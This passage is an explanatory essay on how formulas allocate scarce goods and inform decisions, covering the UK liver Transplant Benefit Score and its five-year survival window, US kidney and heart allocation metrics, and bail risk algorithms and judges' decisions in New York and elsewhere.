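Suppose three patients would live for one, three and eight years without a transplant, and for five, fourteen and sixteen years with one. Allocating by need favours the first patient, who would die soonest without a transplant. Allocating by utility favours the third, who would live longest with one. Allocating by benefit favours the second, who would gain the most years: eleven, compared with four for the first and eight for the third. Most countries allocate livers by need, but the UK chose benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a history of who receives new livers, describes a simulation that compared the options before the UK chose. In the simulation, allocating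 by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years.

The resulting formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, decides only some offers. It covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half the supply. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. People whose livers have suddenly failed come ahead of everyone the score ranks. The scheme also reserves some livers for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions that need a transplant but have lower priority, and ranks those patients by how long they have waited. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a random draw sent 491 of 4,910 livers to this group.

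### Counting survival for five years

The score combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor, as the ethics paper *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains. A patient therefore has a different score for each liver. If L₁ is how long the patient would live with this liver and L₀ how long without it, both in years, the score is in essence

> E[min(L₁, 5)] − E[min(L₀, 5)]

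E is the average over patients like this one, and min(L, 5) stops the count after five years. The scheme expresses the result in days and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, says that the designers set the five-year limit because they had too little data on longer survival. PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. Two hypothetical patients, neither of whom would live beyond five years without a transplant, illustrate the effect the limit can have.

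| | Expected years without a transplant | Expected years with one | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger patient | 3 | 40 | 37 | 4.8 − 3 = 1.8 |
| Older patient | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4.2 − 1 = 3.2 |

The younger patient gains more than four times as much over a lifetime, but the score ranks the older one first. Even an operation that never failed would not change this, because someone who would live for three of the next five years without it can gain at most two years in that period.

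Ranking the older patient first is sometimes sensible. Without a transplant, the older patient will probably die sooner, so if another suitable liver arrives within a year, treating the older patient now may save both. But the score doesn't account for whether the younger patient will get a later liver. By the time one arrives, another older patient may have joined the list and be ranked higher.

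NHS Blood and Transplant says on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page that it expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The five-year limit conflicts with the first aim, because it leaves out 35 of the younger patient's 40 years.

### Younger patients and patients with cancer

Real patients show a similar pattern. A 2024 study by Antony Attia and colleagues, quoted in PSC Support's response, modelled scores from the records of people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. It compared patients of different ages whose disease was equally severe on UKELD, the British severity scale.

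| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. The window is 1,826 days long, so a younger patient predicted to survive 861 days without a transplant could score no more than 965, well below the older group's median. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for a transplant. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to expect one. The American and Eurotransplant severity scores did not favour either age group.

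If younger patients do survive three times as long without a transplant, that is a reason to treat older ones sooner, but the prediction may be wrong. Records of untreated survival stop when a patient gets a liver, and doctors used to choose patients partly by how ill they were. The deaths that transplants prevented are therefore missing from the data, and a model has to estimate when they would have happened. Attia's group warned that such biases and the short follow-up might make the benefit predictions inaccurate.

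A patients' group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that younger people could lose out. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argued that some younger patients seemed unable to get a liver through the scheme however ill they became. But Attia's group acknowledged that the scheme had evened out death rates across ages, so restoring the old pattern would bring back the inequality in death rates that older patients faced before 2018.

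In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to the *Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues questioned how the score treated people with liver cancer. Raj Prasad and colleagues replied that younger people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns.

The reply gives a plausible reason for these patients' low average score, but it is less convincing as a defence of every individual score. Doctors often put people with cancer on the list because of the tumour, while the liver still works fairly well, so a model can learn to associate cancer with longer survival. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records arose in a similar way, from how doctors had selected and treated patients. If two people have the same liver function and only one has a tumour, the tumour should not lengthen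 that person's predicted survival without a transplant.

### Did the scheme save lives?

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared the scheme with the one it replaced, which offered livers to centres by region and let each centre choose patients by estimated need. It found that fewer people died while waiting for a transplant under the new scheme, a fall that Prasad and colleagues also cited in their reply.

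The longer-term results are mixed. In the years before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly, which suggests that the scheme did not simply replace deaths on the list with deaths after surgery.

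These comparisons can't show how much the formula contributed, because the UK began sharing livers nationally and ranking patients by benefit on the same day. National sharing might have reduced deaths under a simpler rule too. The comparisons also can't yet test the claim about life-years, because a patient who received a liver at 30 in 2018 may live until the 2050s.

### From benefit back to need

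NHS Blood and Transplant had already adjusted the score before the 2025 review. It updated the survival estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer, even though that factor was statistically significant. These changes altered the predictions, but the objective was still to maximise benefit.

In its *NLOS* response, PSC Support welcomes the recommendation in the review's September 2025 draft for a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical facts beyond UKELD. The draft also advised against using age as an unadjusted variable, and recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. A score based mainly on disease severity would probably remove much of the age gap, since the younger and older patients in Edinburgh were equally ill by that measure. Adopting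 it would also mean no longer trying to direct livers to the patients who would gain most.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the liver specialist of that name who signed the critical *Lancet* letter. In July 2026, the organisation's page about the scheme still described the Transplant Benefit Score, so the decision to redesign the system had not yet produced a public replacement. PSC Support had reason to worry about delay, because some adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

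Until the new system arrives, livers allocated outside the formula can help some patients. Doctors can choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and PSC Support says this freedom has been a lifeline for some of its members. It lets a centre help a patient whose score has repeatedly been too low for an offer, but it also makes patients' chances depend on where they live.

### The American plan for kidneys

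US officials considered a benefit formula for kidneys and dropped it. Most people with kidney failure can survive for years on dialysis, which cleans the blood by machine, and the old rules gave great weight to waiting time. A national committee began revising those rules in 2004. Its best-known proposal, presented publicly in 2007, was to rank patients largely by "life years from transplant", or LYFT.

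LYFT subtracted a patient's expected life on dialysis from their expected life with a particular kidney, and counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant. Someone who would live for 10 years on dialysis, or 25 with a kidney that lasted throughout, would have a LYFT of 25 − (0.8 × 10) = 17. An older person who would live for 5 years on dialysis, or 11 with a transplant, would have a LYFT of 7.

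The UK liver score and LYFT both subtract a patient's expected survival without a transplant from their expected survival with one, but they tend to favour opposite age groups. LYFT counted survival over a patient's whole lifetime, so younger patients usually had more to gain. The UK score counts only the first five years, which removes most of that advantage. The choice of time horizon can therefore matter as much as the choice to maximise benefit.

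In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson recounts the history of the kidney rules and highlights four practices: public participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. The committee held public meetings and published its proposals. Analysts simulated how each version would change the number of transplants going to different groups, so people could object to specific consequences before the rules took effect. Many objected to LYFT. Older patients stood to lose transplants, the formula was hard to explain, and critics doubted that it could predict an individual's survival well enough.

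The committee then considered offering most kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It abandoned that idea too, after federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination. Under the compromise that took effect in December 2014, the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival after a transplant. That forecast uses only age, time on dialysis, diabetes and whether the patient has had an earlier transplant. For the remaining kidneys, waiting time matters much more, and hard-to-match patients get extra priority. The rules also count waiting time from when a patient begins dialysis, even if a doctor refers them for a transplant years later.

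The compromise gave up some of the life-years projected under LYFT to give older patients a better chance of a transplant. A reasonable person could still prefer LYFT, but the simulations at least showed the loss. The process was slow, taking ten years, and public meetings are easier for transplant professionals to attend than for patients who spend three days a week on dialysis. Even so, the objections changed the rules before they took effect, whereas the British warning of 2015 did not prevent the problem it described.

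### When an accurate predictor picks the wrong patient

Even if everyone agreed to maximise survival, a predictor could score very well and still lead to bad allocations. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) examines the concordance index, or C-index, the usual measure for judging survival models. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, much like the discrimination measure on which doctors and models scored about equally.

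Take 100 candidates for one heart, and suppose candidate 1 would survive for one year after the transplant, candidate 2 for two years, and so on up to 100. (The numbers are unrealistic but make the sums easy.) A model orders candidates 2 to 100 perfectly, then mistakenly puts candidate 1 at the top. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and the model gets only the 99 pairs involving candidate 1 wrong. Its C-index is therefore

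> 1 − 99/4,950 = 0.98

A surgeon who follows the model gives the heart to the person who will gain least from it, which yields one year. Drawing lots would yield 50.5 years on average.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that a high C-index alone can't guarantee a better result than drawing lots, however someone chooses from the predictions. The index counts every pair of candidates equally, but a single heart goes only to the candidate ranked first, so a model can score well and still put the worst candidate at the top. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that real models usually make this error, but a hospital can't rule it out by looking at the C-index.

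They recommend a measure that engineers use for search engines, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). For the top k patients on a model's list, it starts with

> DCG@k = T₁/log₂(2) + T₂/log₂(3) + … + Tₖ/log₂(k + 1)

Here Tᵢ is the true survival of the patient the model ranks in place i. The logarithms make lower places count for less. Dividing the sum by its value for a perfect ranking gives NDCG, which is at most 1. When k is 1, NDCG is the survival of the model's first choice divided by that of the best candidate. In the example this is 1/100, or 0.01, a low score that reflects the model's mistake. When k is 2, it rises to 0.39 because the model's second choice is the best candidate.

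The researchers tested the idea on the US registry of adult heart transplants, which goes back to 1987. Many recipients are still alive, so nobody knows how long they will survive. The researchers first used an ordinary model to fill in these missing times. Then they trained another model to predict survival, penalising it for wrongly ordered pairs, with larger penalties for mistakes that would reduce NDCG more. To check the method, they took patients whose survival times they knew and hid some of those times during training.

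| Ordinary model | C-index before retraining | C-index after | NDCG@1 before | NDCG@1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.230 | 0.437 |
| Cox | 0.623 | 0.637 | 0.288 | 0.494 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.631 | 0.639 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| DeepSurv | 0.626 | 0.637 | 0.272 | 0.406 |
| DeepHit | 0.626 | 0.637 | 0.216 | 0.450 |

The Kaplan–Meier method gives everyone the same forecast, so its first choice is arbitrary. DeepHit, a neural network, ordered far more pairs of patients correctly but did no better at picking the top patient until the researchers retrained it. For every method except Kaplan–Meier, the C-index, which is the usual measure, hardly changed while the quality of the first choice improved by at least half. The results varied a good deal between test runs, but they are strong evidence that the C-index misses something important.

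The size of the gain is less certain on the full registry, where the missing survival times really are unknown. The researchers estimated NDCG in two ways. By the first estimate, retraining raised the Cox model's first choice from 70% of the best possible survival to 83%, an increase of about a fifth. By the second, the figure more than doubled, from 16% to 37%.

The paper estimates that its method would add nearly 50,000 life-years annually in the United States. It multiplies 4,000 transplants a year by a median survival of 12 years for the transplanted heart, which gives 48,000 life-years, and assumes that doubling NDCG@1 would double that total. The average heart would then have to last about 24 years, although the models predict survival only up to 20. NDCG@1 also measures only one choice from a large pool, but the 4,000 hearts have to go to 4,000 different people. Once the best candidates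 have received theirs, the remaining hearts go to people with shorter expected survival. The method may well save many life-years, but the estimate should not guide policy until someone has simulated a whole year of donors and patients.

### What a better predictor leaves open

The heart model maximises how long the transplanted organ lasts. The British Liver Trust would call this utility, because it ignores how long the patient could live without the organ. Zilberstein and colleagues defend the choice by noting that heart patients on the waiting list usually have little time left, so survival after the transplant accounts for most of the benefit. This is a reasonable approximation, but the model could still favour a fairly stable patient over one who will die this week without a transplant.

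Better data could fix some faults in the liver score. With longer follow-up, the formula could count ten or twenty years of survival, and a better model could estimate untreated survival more accurately for younger patients and people with cancer. These changes would make the score better at maximising life-years, but they would also direct more livers to younger patients. Some older patients would object for the same reasons that Americans objected to LYFT, and more accurate forecasts would clarify that disagreement but not resolve it.

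Another choice is whether to count quality of life. The liver score counts a day of constant illness the same as a day of good health. One patient quoted by PSC Support had itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible, and another had planned suicide after a couple of years on the list. Even if the score predicted survival perfectly, it would not count the suffering that a transplant could end for these patients. According to the review's draft, risk of death doesn't fully capture need, but doctors lack a validated way to measure quality of life in this setting.

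The British Liver Trust explains that the scheme mostly ignores waiting time because research shows that counting it doesn't serve the goals of need, utility or benefit. That reason is sufficient only if no other goals matter. Someone who has waited three years may have a fair claim to go before an equally ill newcomer, even if both would live equally long after the operation. The American kidney rules give this claim considerable weight.

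An objective can also make information that people would rather exclude seem relevant. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers using forecasts of patients' behaviour to get more benefit from scarce livers. If the only aim were to maximise life-years, the formula should include any fact that improved the forecast. People who think a patient's past shouldn't count against them need a constraint or a different objective, because more accurate forecasts would only strengthen the case for including that past. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* is more favourable to benefit scores and holds that doctors can accurately predict survival after a transplant, but it accepts that the profession hasn't agreed whether allocation should consider benefit at all.

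Changing the priorities in an allocation policy can substantially change who receives a heart, even without a new predictor. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the UK had placed children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and that urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgent adults. In December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would often go to the top of the list from the following week, and it expected child heart transplants to rise by a third. Unless the number of donors grows, some of those additional hearts would otherwise have gone to adults.

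## What is a bail decision meant to achieve?

Legislators and higher courts set the aims of American bail judges, whereas the planners of the liver scheme had to choose between need, utility and benefit themselves. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court described detention before trial as a "carefully limited exception" to liberty. Defendants are still legally innocent, and a judge may restrict their freedom to make sure that they return to court and, in most places, to protect the public. For example, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, had to consider the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, along with factors such as ties to the community.

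These aims don't yet define an optimisation problem, because they don't specify how much jailing a given reduction in risk is worth. A legislature could cap the number of people in jail and aim for as few missed court dates as possible, or cap missed dates and aim for as little jailing as possible.

New York had narrower rules than most states. Until legislators rewrote parts of the bail statute in 2019, judges there were supposed to consider only what it would take to bring the defendant back to court, not whether the defendant was a danger to the public. They could look at a defendant's job, family ties and criminal record, but only to judge whether the person would return. A formula is most likely to capture the goal of a decision when there is only one goal, and the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm uses New York data.

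### A simulation in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. About 758,000 cases involved a decision on release, and the researchers set aside 203,000 of these for a final test. Their algorithm adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses facts the judge also had, such as the current charge and the defendant's record, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

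The target variable is failure to appear in court. The paper often calls this "crime" for convenience, which makes its headline results easy to misread. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and for every 100 defendants who came before them, about 11.3 went free and then missed court. The researchers simulated both of the policies that a legislature might choose:

- If the city had jailed the same number of people but picked them by predicted risk, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7%, to about 8.5 per 100 defendants.
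- If it had accepted the same number of missed dates, it could have jailed 41.9% fewer people, or about 15% of defendants instead of 26%.

Much of the gain comes from defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. The jails also held many people with much lower predicted risk, so detaining more of the riskiest defendants and releasing an equal number of lower-risk ones would reduce missed court dates without increasing the jail population.

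### Outcomes that nobody observes

The simulation has to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, which no record can show. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

Suppose 100 young men have identical records. Fifty have a relative in the courtroom. The judge releases them, and five miss their court date. The judge jails the other fifty, 25 of whom would have missed theirs. The data cover only the released men and don't record whether a relative was present, so a model will estimate a 10% risk for all such men when the true risk is 30%. If a city relied on the model and released all 100, it would see thirty missed court dates instead of the ten it expected.

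Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, lenient judges might release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. The algorithm could then choose the ten riskiest of the 90 to jail. Because the lenient judges released all ten, we know whether they missed court. If six did, the algorithm would release 80 defendants, as the strict judges did, but 12 would miss court instead of 15.

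In the real data, the algorithm could match the reduction that stricter judges achieved with about 48% of the extra jailing. The stricter judges picked additional defendants from all levels of predicted risk, rather than simply jailing those with the next highest risk.

This is the study's strongest evidence, but it covers only the effect of jailing more defendants. It can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail, and both headline figures depend on such releases. The researchers assumed that these defendants would behave like released ones with similar records. When they assumed instead that these defendants were riskier than their records suggested, the gain shrank but did not disappear.

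Liu and colleagues point out that a judge often sets an amount of bail, which the defendant then pays or doesn't, so whether an outcome is missing can depend on the defendant's savings as well as the judge's opinion. Researchers still disagree about how to treat cases with missing outcomes when building a model. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compared five approaches on court data from Pennsylvania and asked whether each was legally defensible. A model that counts everyone denied bail as a failure, for instance, would learn to repeat past judges' suspicions.

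### Judging a judge by one outcome

Even perfect data on missed court dates would not show whether the algorithm decides better than a judge, because the judge may have been pursuing other goals too. An evaluation that scores only missed dates will count the pursuit of those goals as error, a problem Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues call omitted-payoff bias.

For example, suppose a judge must jail one of two defendants. Alice has a 30% chance of missing court and looks after two small children. Brian has a 20% chance and lives alone. Suppose also that a missed date does 10 units of harm, jailing Alice does 5 and jailing Brian does 1. Jailing Alice and releasing Brian has an expected harm of 5 + (0.2 × 10) = 7. Jailing Brian and releasing Alice has an expected harm of 1 + (0.3 × 10) = 4. The judge jails Brian, which does less expected harm overall but looks like a mistake if only missed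 dates are counted. An algorithm that jailed Alice instead would reduce expected missed dates by a third but increase total expected harm by 75%.

The problem is smaller for bail than for sentencing, because *Man and machine* (2026) notes that judges ordinarily weigh retribution and deterrence too when sentencing. New York judges may still have had other aims in bail decisions, regardless of what the statute allowed, so the researchers tested the most likely ones.

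The simulated policy reduced every category of crime the researchers examined, including violent crime, so the gap can't be explained by supposing that judges accepted more missed court dates in order to prevent violence. Because judges might also have wanted to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants, the researchers reran the simulation with constraints on race, keeping the total number of people jailed the same.

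| Release rule | Reduction in missed dates | Black and Hispanic share of those jailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges' actual decisions | – | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, no constraint | 24.7% | 90.1% |
| Algorithm, each group's share of the jailed held at the judges' level | 24.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, equal release rates for each group | 23.0% | 82.0% |

The constraints cost very little, which means that concern about these racial shares can't explain the judges' results either.

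Another test compared judges' actual decisions with those of a model built to predict what a judge would usually do with a given defendant. Following the model led to better results. On the whole, judges did worse on days when they departed from their usual practice. Similar inconsistency probably hurts experts in the studies Meehl collected.

These tests can rule out only goals that are measured in the data. The court files did not reliably show who would lose a job or a home, or who was too ill to cope in a cell. A judge who departs from their usual practice for such a reason will look inconsistent, and the measured outcome may get worse even if the judge achieved what they intended. New York law did not permit judges to accept a higher risk of missed court dates out of mercy. Judges who did so were not following the statute, but that doesn't show they were bad at predicting.

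Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, studied the same court system with a test that allows for judges' preferences and private information. A judge may care more about a missed court date for some kinds of defendant than for others. But among defendants who are alike in everything the judge might care about, the judge should jail the riskier ones first. If the judge releases high-risk defendants in such a group and jails others whose risk was lower on any believable estimate, those preferences can't explain the pattern. In a companion article, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes of this sort. Researchers must specify which characteristics a judge might care about, so the test limits how much omitted payoffs could explain but doesn't rule them out.

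### Missed dates and new arrests

A defendant who fails to appear in court may have fled abroad or mixed up the date, and the target variable records both as 1. The case for jail is far stronger for someone who flees, since someone who mixed up the date will probably come back after a phone call. Gouldin (2024), a law professor, argues for better definitions and measurement of pretrial risks, and wants judges to do more to help defendants succeed on release.

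Re-arrest, the usual target for public safety, has a different weakness because it is an inaccurate measure of offending. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing. Suppose that in each of two districts, 20 of every 100 released defendants commit an offence, but the police arrest ten of those 20 in the first district and five in the second. A model trained on arrests will rate people from the first district as twice as dangerous as people from the second. The stroke records have the same fault, because a diagnosis depended on whether the person saw a doctor.

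Re-arrest also combines very different offences. In the New York data, police re-arrested about 26% of released defendants before their cases ended, but fewer than 4% for a violent crime. A judge who hears that a defendant has a high risk of "new criminal activity" may picture something much worse than the non-violent offences, such as shoplifting, that account for most re-arrests. Separate scores for violence help, but rarer outcomes are harder to predict for any individual.

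### Reminding people to come to court

New York had a cheaper way than jail to reduce missed court dates. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) redesigned the summonses that police hand out for low-level offences. They moved the details of the court appearance to the top of the form and stated in bold type that missing it would lead to a warrant, which reduced failures to appear by 13%. In a second study, they also sent text messages in the week before the court date, which cut failures by a further 21% on average. That study covered 20,000 people in 2017 and 2018, according to J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court in New York City*. Over three years, the two changes led to about 30,000 fewer arrest warrants.

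A good share of the people who miss court must therefore not know the date or forget it, since a text message would not stop somebody determined to flee. Later research in New York fits this explanation. The city's pretrial agency hired researchers to build a new release tool from 1.6 million arrest records, and they found that defendants who gave a phone number and address were more likely to turn up, according to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. Having a phone number may indicate a settled life, but it also lets a lawyer or relative ring the defendant.

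The 2018 simulation could not have shown any of this, because its feasible set contained only jail and release. If 100 defendants each had a 30% chance of missing court, and reminders worked as well for them as for people with summonses, reminders would prevent about six missed dates. A court would have to jail 21 of the defendants to prevent as many.

Reminders may have a smaller effect in serious cases, because someone facing ten years in prison has more reason to run than someone with a summons for drinking in public. They also failed to prevent most missed court dates. It still makes sense to remind everyone first and then predict who is likely to miss court anyway, which is a different target variable from the one in the old records.

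In laboratory experiments, Fishbane and colleagues found that laypeople believed more strongly than criminal justice professionals that defendants miss court on purpose. This belief reduced their support for measures that make court information easier to notice.

### What jail does to the case and the defendant

A formula that ranks people by risk treats every night in jail as equally harmful, or as harmless if the number of jail places is fixed. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, measured some of the effects of detention that this leaves out. They used court and tax records from Philadelphia and Miami and, like the New York study, relied on the near-random assignment of judges. If defendants assigned to a strict judge fare worse later than those assigned to a lenient one, the extra detention is the likely reason.

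The version published in 2018 covers about 420,000 cases. Releasing a defendant soon after the bail hearing reduced the chance of a conviction by 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer people pleaded guilty. It raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about nine points and the chance of a missed court date by about 16 points. Detention had no detectable effect on crime overall, because it prevented some offences before trial but seemed to increase offending afterwards.

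The finding on guilty pleas shows a problem with scoring bail decisions by attendance. A detained defendant who pleads guilty in order to go home can't miss a later trial date, so the plea counts as a success even if the defendant was innocent. Detention has then changed the outcome of the case, which no statute lists among the purposes of bail.

These estimates apply to marginal defendants, whom some judges would release and others would jail. They don't show that courts should free the people whom every judge detains. For marginal defendants, Dobbie and colleagues estimate the net benefit of release at roughly $55,000 to $99,000 per person, largely because of higher earnings over many years. Of the two policies simulated for New York, the one that jails fewer people therefore looks better than the one that jails the same number but chooses them more accurately.

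Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, sets out what a fuller objective would have to weigh. Releasing more people preserves their liberty and jobs, but it uses court resources when they flee and can cause victims harm and fear. Yang leaves policymakers to decide which of these to count. It is hard to value a victim's fear or a month of freedom, but leaving them out of a formula in effect gives them zero weight.

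### From simulation to the courtroom

In practice, judges see the risk score but can ignore it. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011 and created a presumption that low- and moderate-risk defendants would be released without paying. According to The Intercept (2020), Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million cases there found that releases without bail money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. The number of people who left jail rose much less, and missed court dates and pretrial crime increased slightly. Stevenson mainly compared periods before and after the law, so other changes may have contributed, but her results show no sign of the large gains that the New York simulation predicted.

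According to an opinion piece in The Hill, pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after reforms that included a risk tool, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after officials adopted one.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, where Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation that accounts for local resources and how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number was even. Assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

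The judge could release defendants on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or require cash bail. The figures below come from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses interim data on 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
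| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often but left the use of cash bail almost unchanged. Imai and colleagues found that it had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

To find out whether the decisions became more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to get round the missing outcomes. Let B be the share of defendants who must pay cash bail, M the share who receive a signature bond and then misbehave, and π the share who would misbehave if everyone received a signature bond. The court can observe B and M, but not π. Of the people who would misbehave, π − M had to pay bail, so the share who had to pay needlessly is B − (π − M). Adding both kinds of error gives

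> total errors = M + B − (π − M) = B + 2M − π

Random assignment makes π the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group's errors from the other's. If the judge required bail equally often in both groups, and misbehaviour after a signature bond fell from 10% of cases to 9%, total errors would fall by two percentage points.

In the trial, the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. No court let the PSA decide alone, but the researchers calculated limits on how well it would have done. It would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, chiefly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have complied without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

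That count weights the two kinds of error equally. A county that considered a violent crime much worse than unnecessary cash bail might rate the PSA better, which is another example of Recht's metrical determinism. The trial also tested a simple points system in one county, so it doesn't refute the New York result for a much more complex model. It does show that judges can be given a risk score for years with very little effect.

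*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a later randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where the judge makes the first decision from a file without seeing the defendant. This removes one source of doubt, because the judge can't respond to the defendant's manner or to relatives in the courtroom. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other material in those files, so they have a better chance of checking whether judges use information that a model lacks.

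*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines how well judges do when they override an algorithm's recommendations. It uses data from one US city, starting in October 2016, and again relies on the near-random assignment of cases. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to a striking event.

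The results from Dane County and from this city are compatible, because a tool can rank defendants in roughly the right order and still recommend bail too often. In that case, a judge who is more lenient than the tool will make fewer errors. Fixing the problem requires changing the threshold for recommending bail rather than improving the model. Following Meehl's advice on experts' exceptions, a court could also give more discretion to judges whose overrides turn out well, though it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

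### When judges pursue other goals

Some of the goals that an evaluation omits are bad, such as the money Illinois officials made by selling paroles. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct hardly changed. This pattern suggests that the judges were trying to win re-election, since it is hard to think of a legitimate purpose of bail that becomes more important just before a vote.

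In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated that two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from judges treating defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently. The measure includes these differences whatever their cause, including mistaken predictions as well as prejudice.

Avoiding blame may be the most common unstated goal. If a released defendant kills somebody, newspapers may name the judge, but nobody can identify the jailed defendants who would have returned to court and harmed no one. Albright found evidence that this affects decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already received risk predictions before 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail below a certain level of risk. For cases near that level, the recommendation increased lenient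 decisions by about 30% to 40%, although the predictions were no more informative than before. Albright suggests that the recommendation made judges more lenient because they could share the blame if things went wrong.

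## Can several purposes be combined into one objective?

A bail judge in New York had one official aim, but a judge sentencing an offender usually has four. These are retribution (giving offenders the punishment they deserve), deterrence (discouraging crime through the threat of punishment), incapacitation (locking offenders up so they can't commit more crimes) and rehabilitation (helping offenders change). US federal law requires judges to consider all four and to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve them. It doesn't rank them or specify how much of one to give up for another.

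The four purposes often favour the same sentence, but they can conflict. Someone who killed an abusive husband may deserve serious punishment but be very unlikely to kill again. Someone who steals from shops to pay for drugs may be almost certain to steal again but deserve only mild punishment.

### What a risk score tells a sentencing judge

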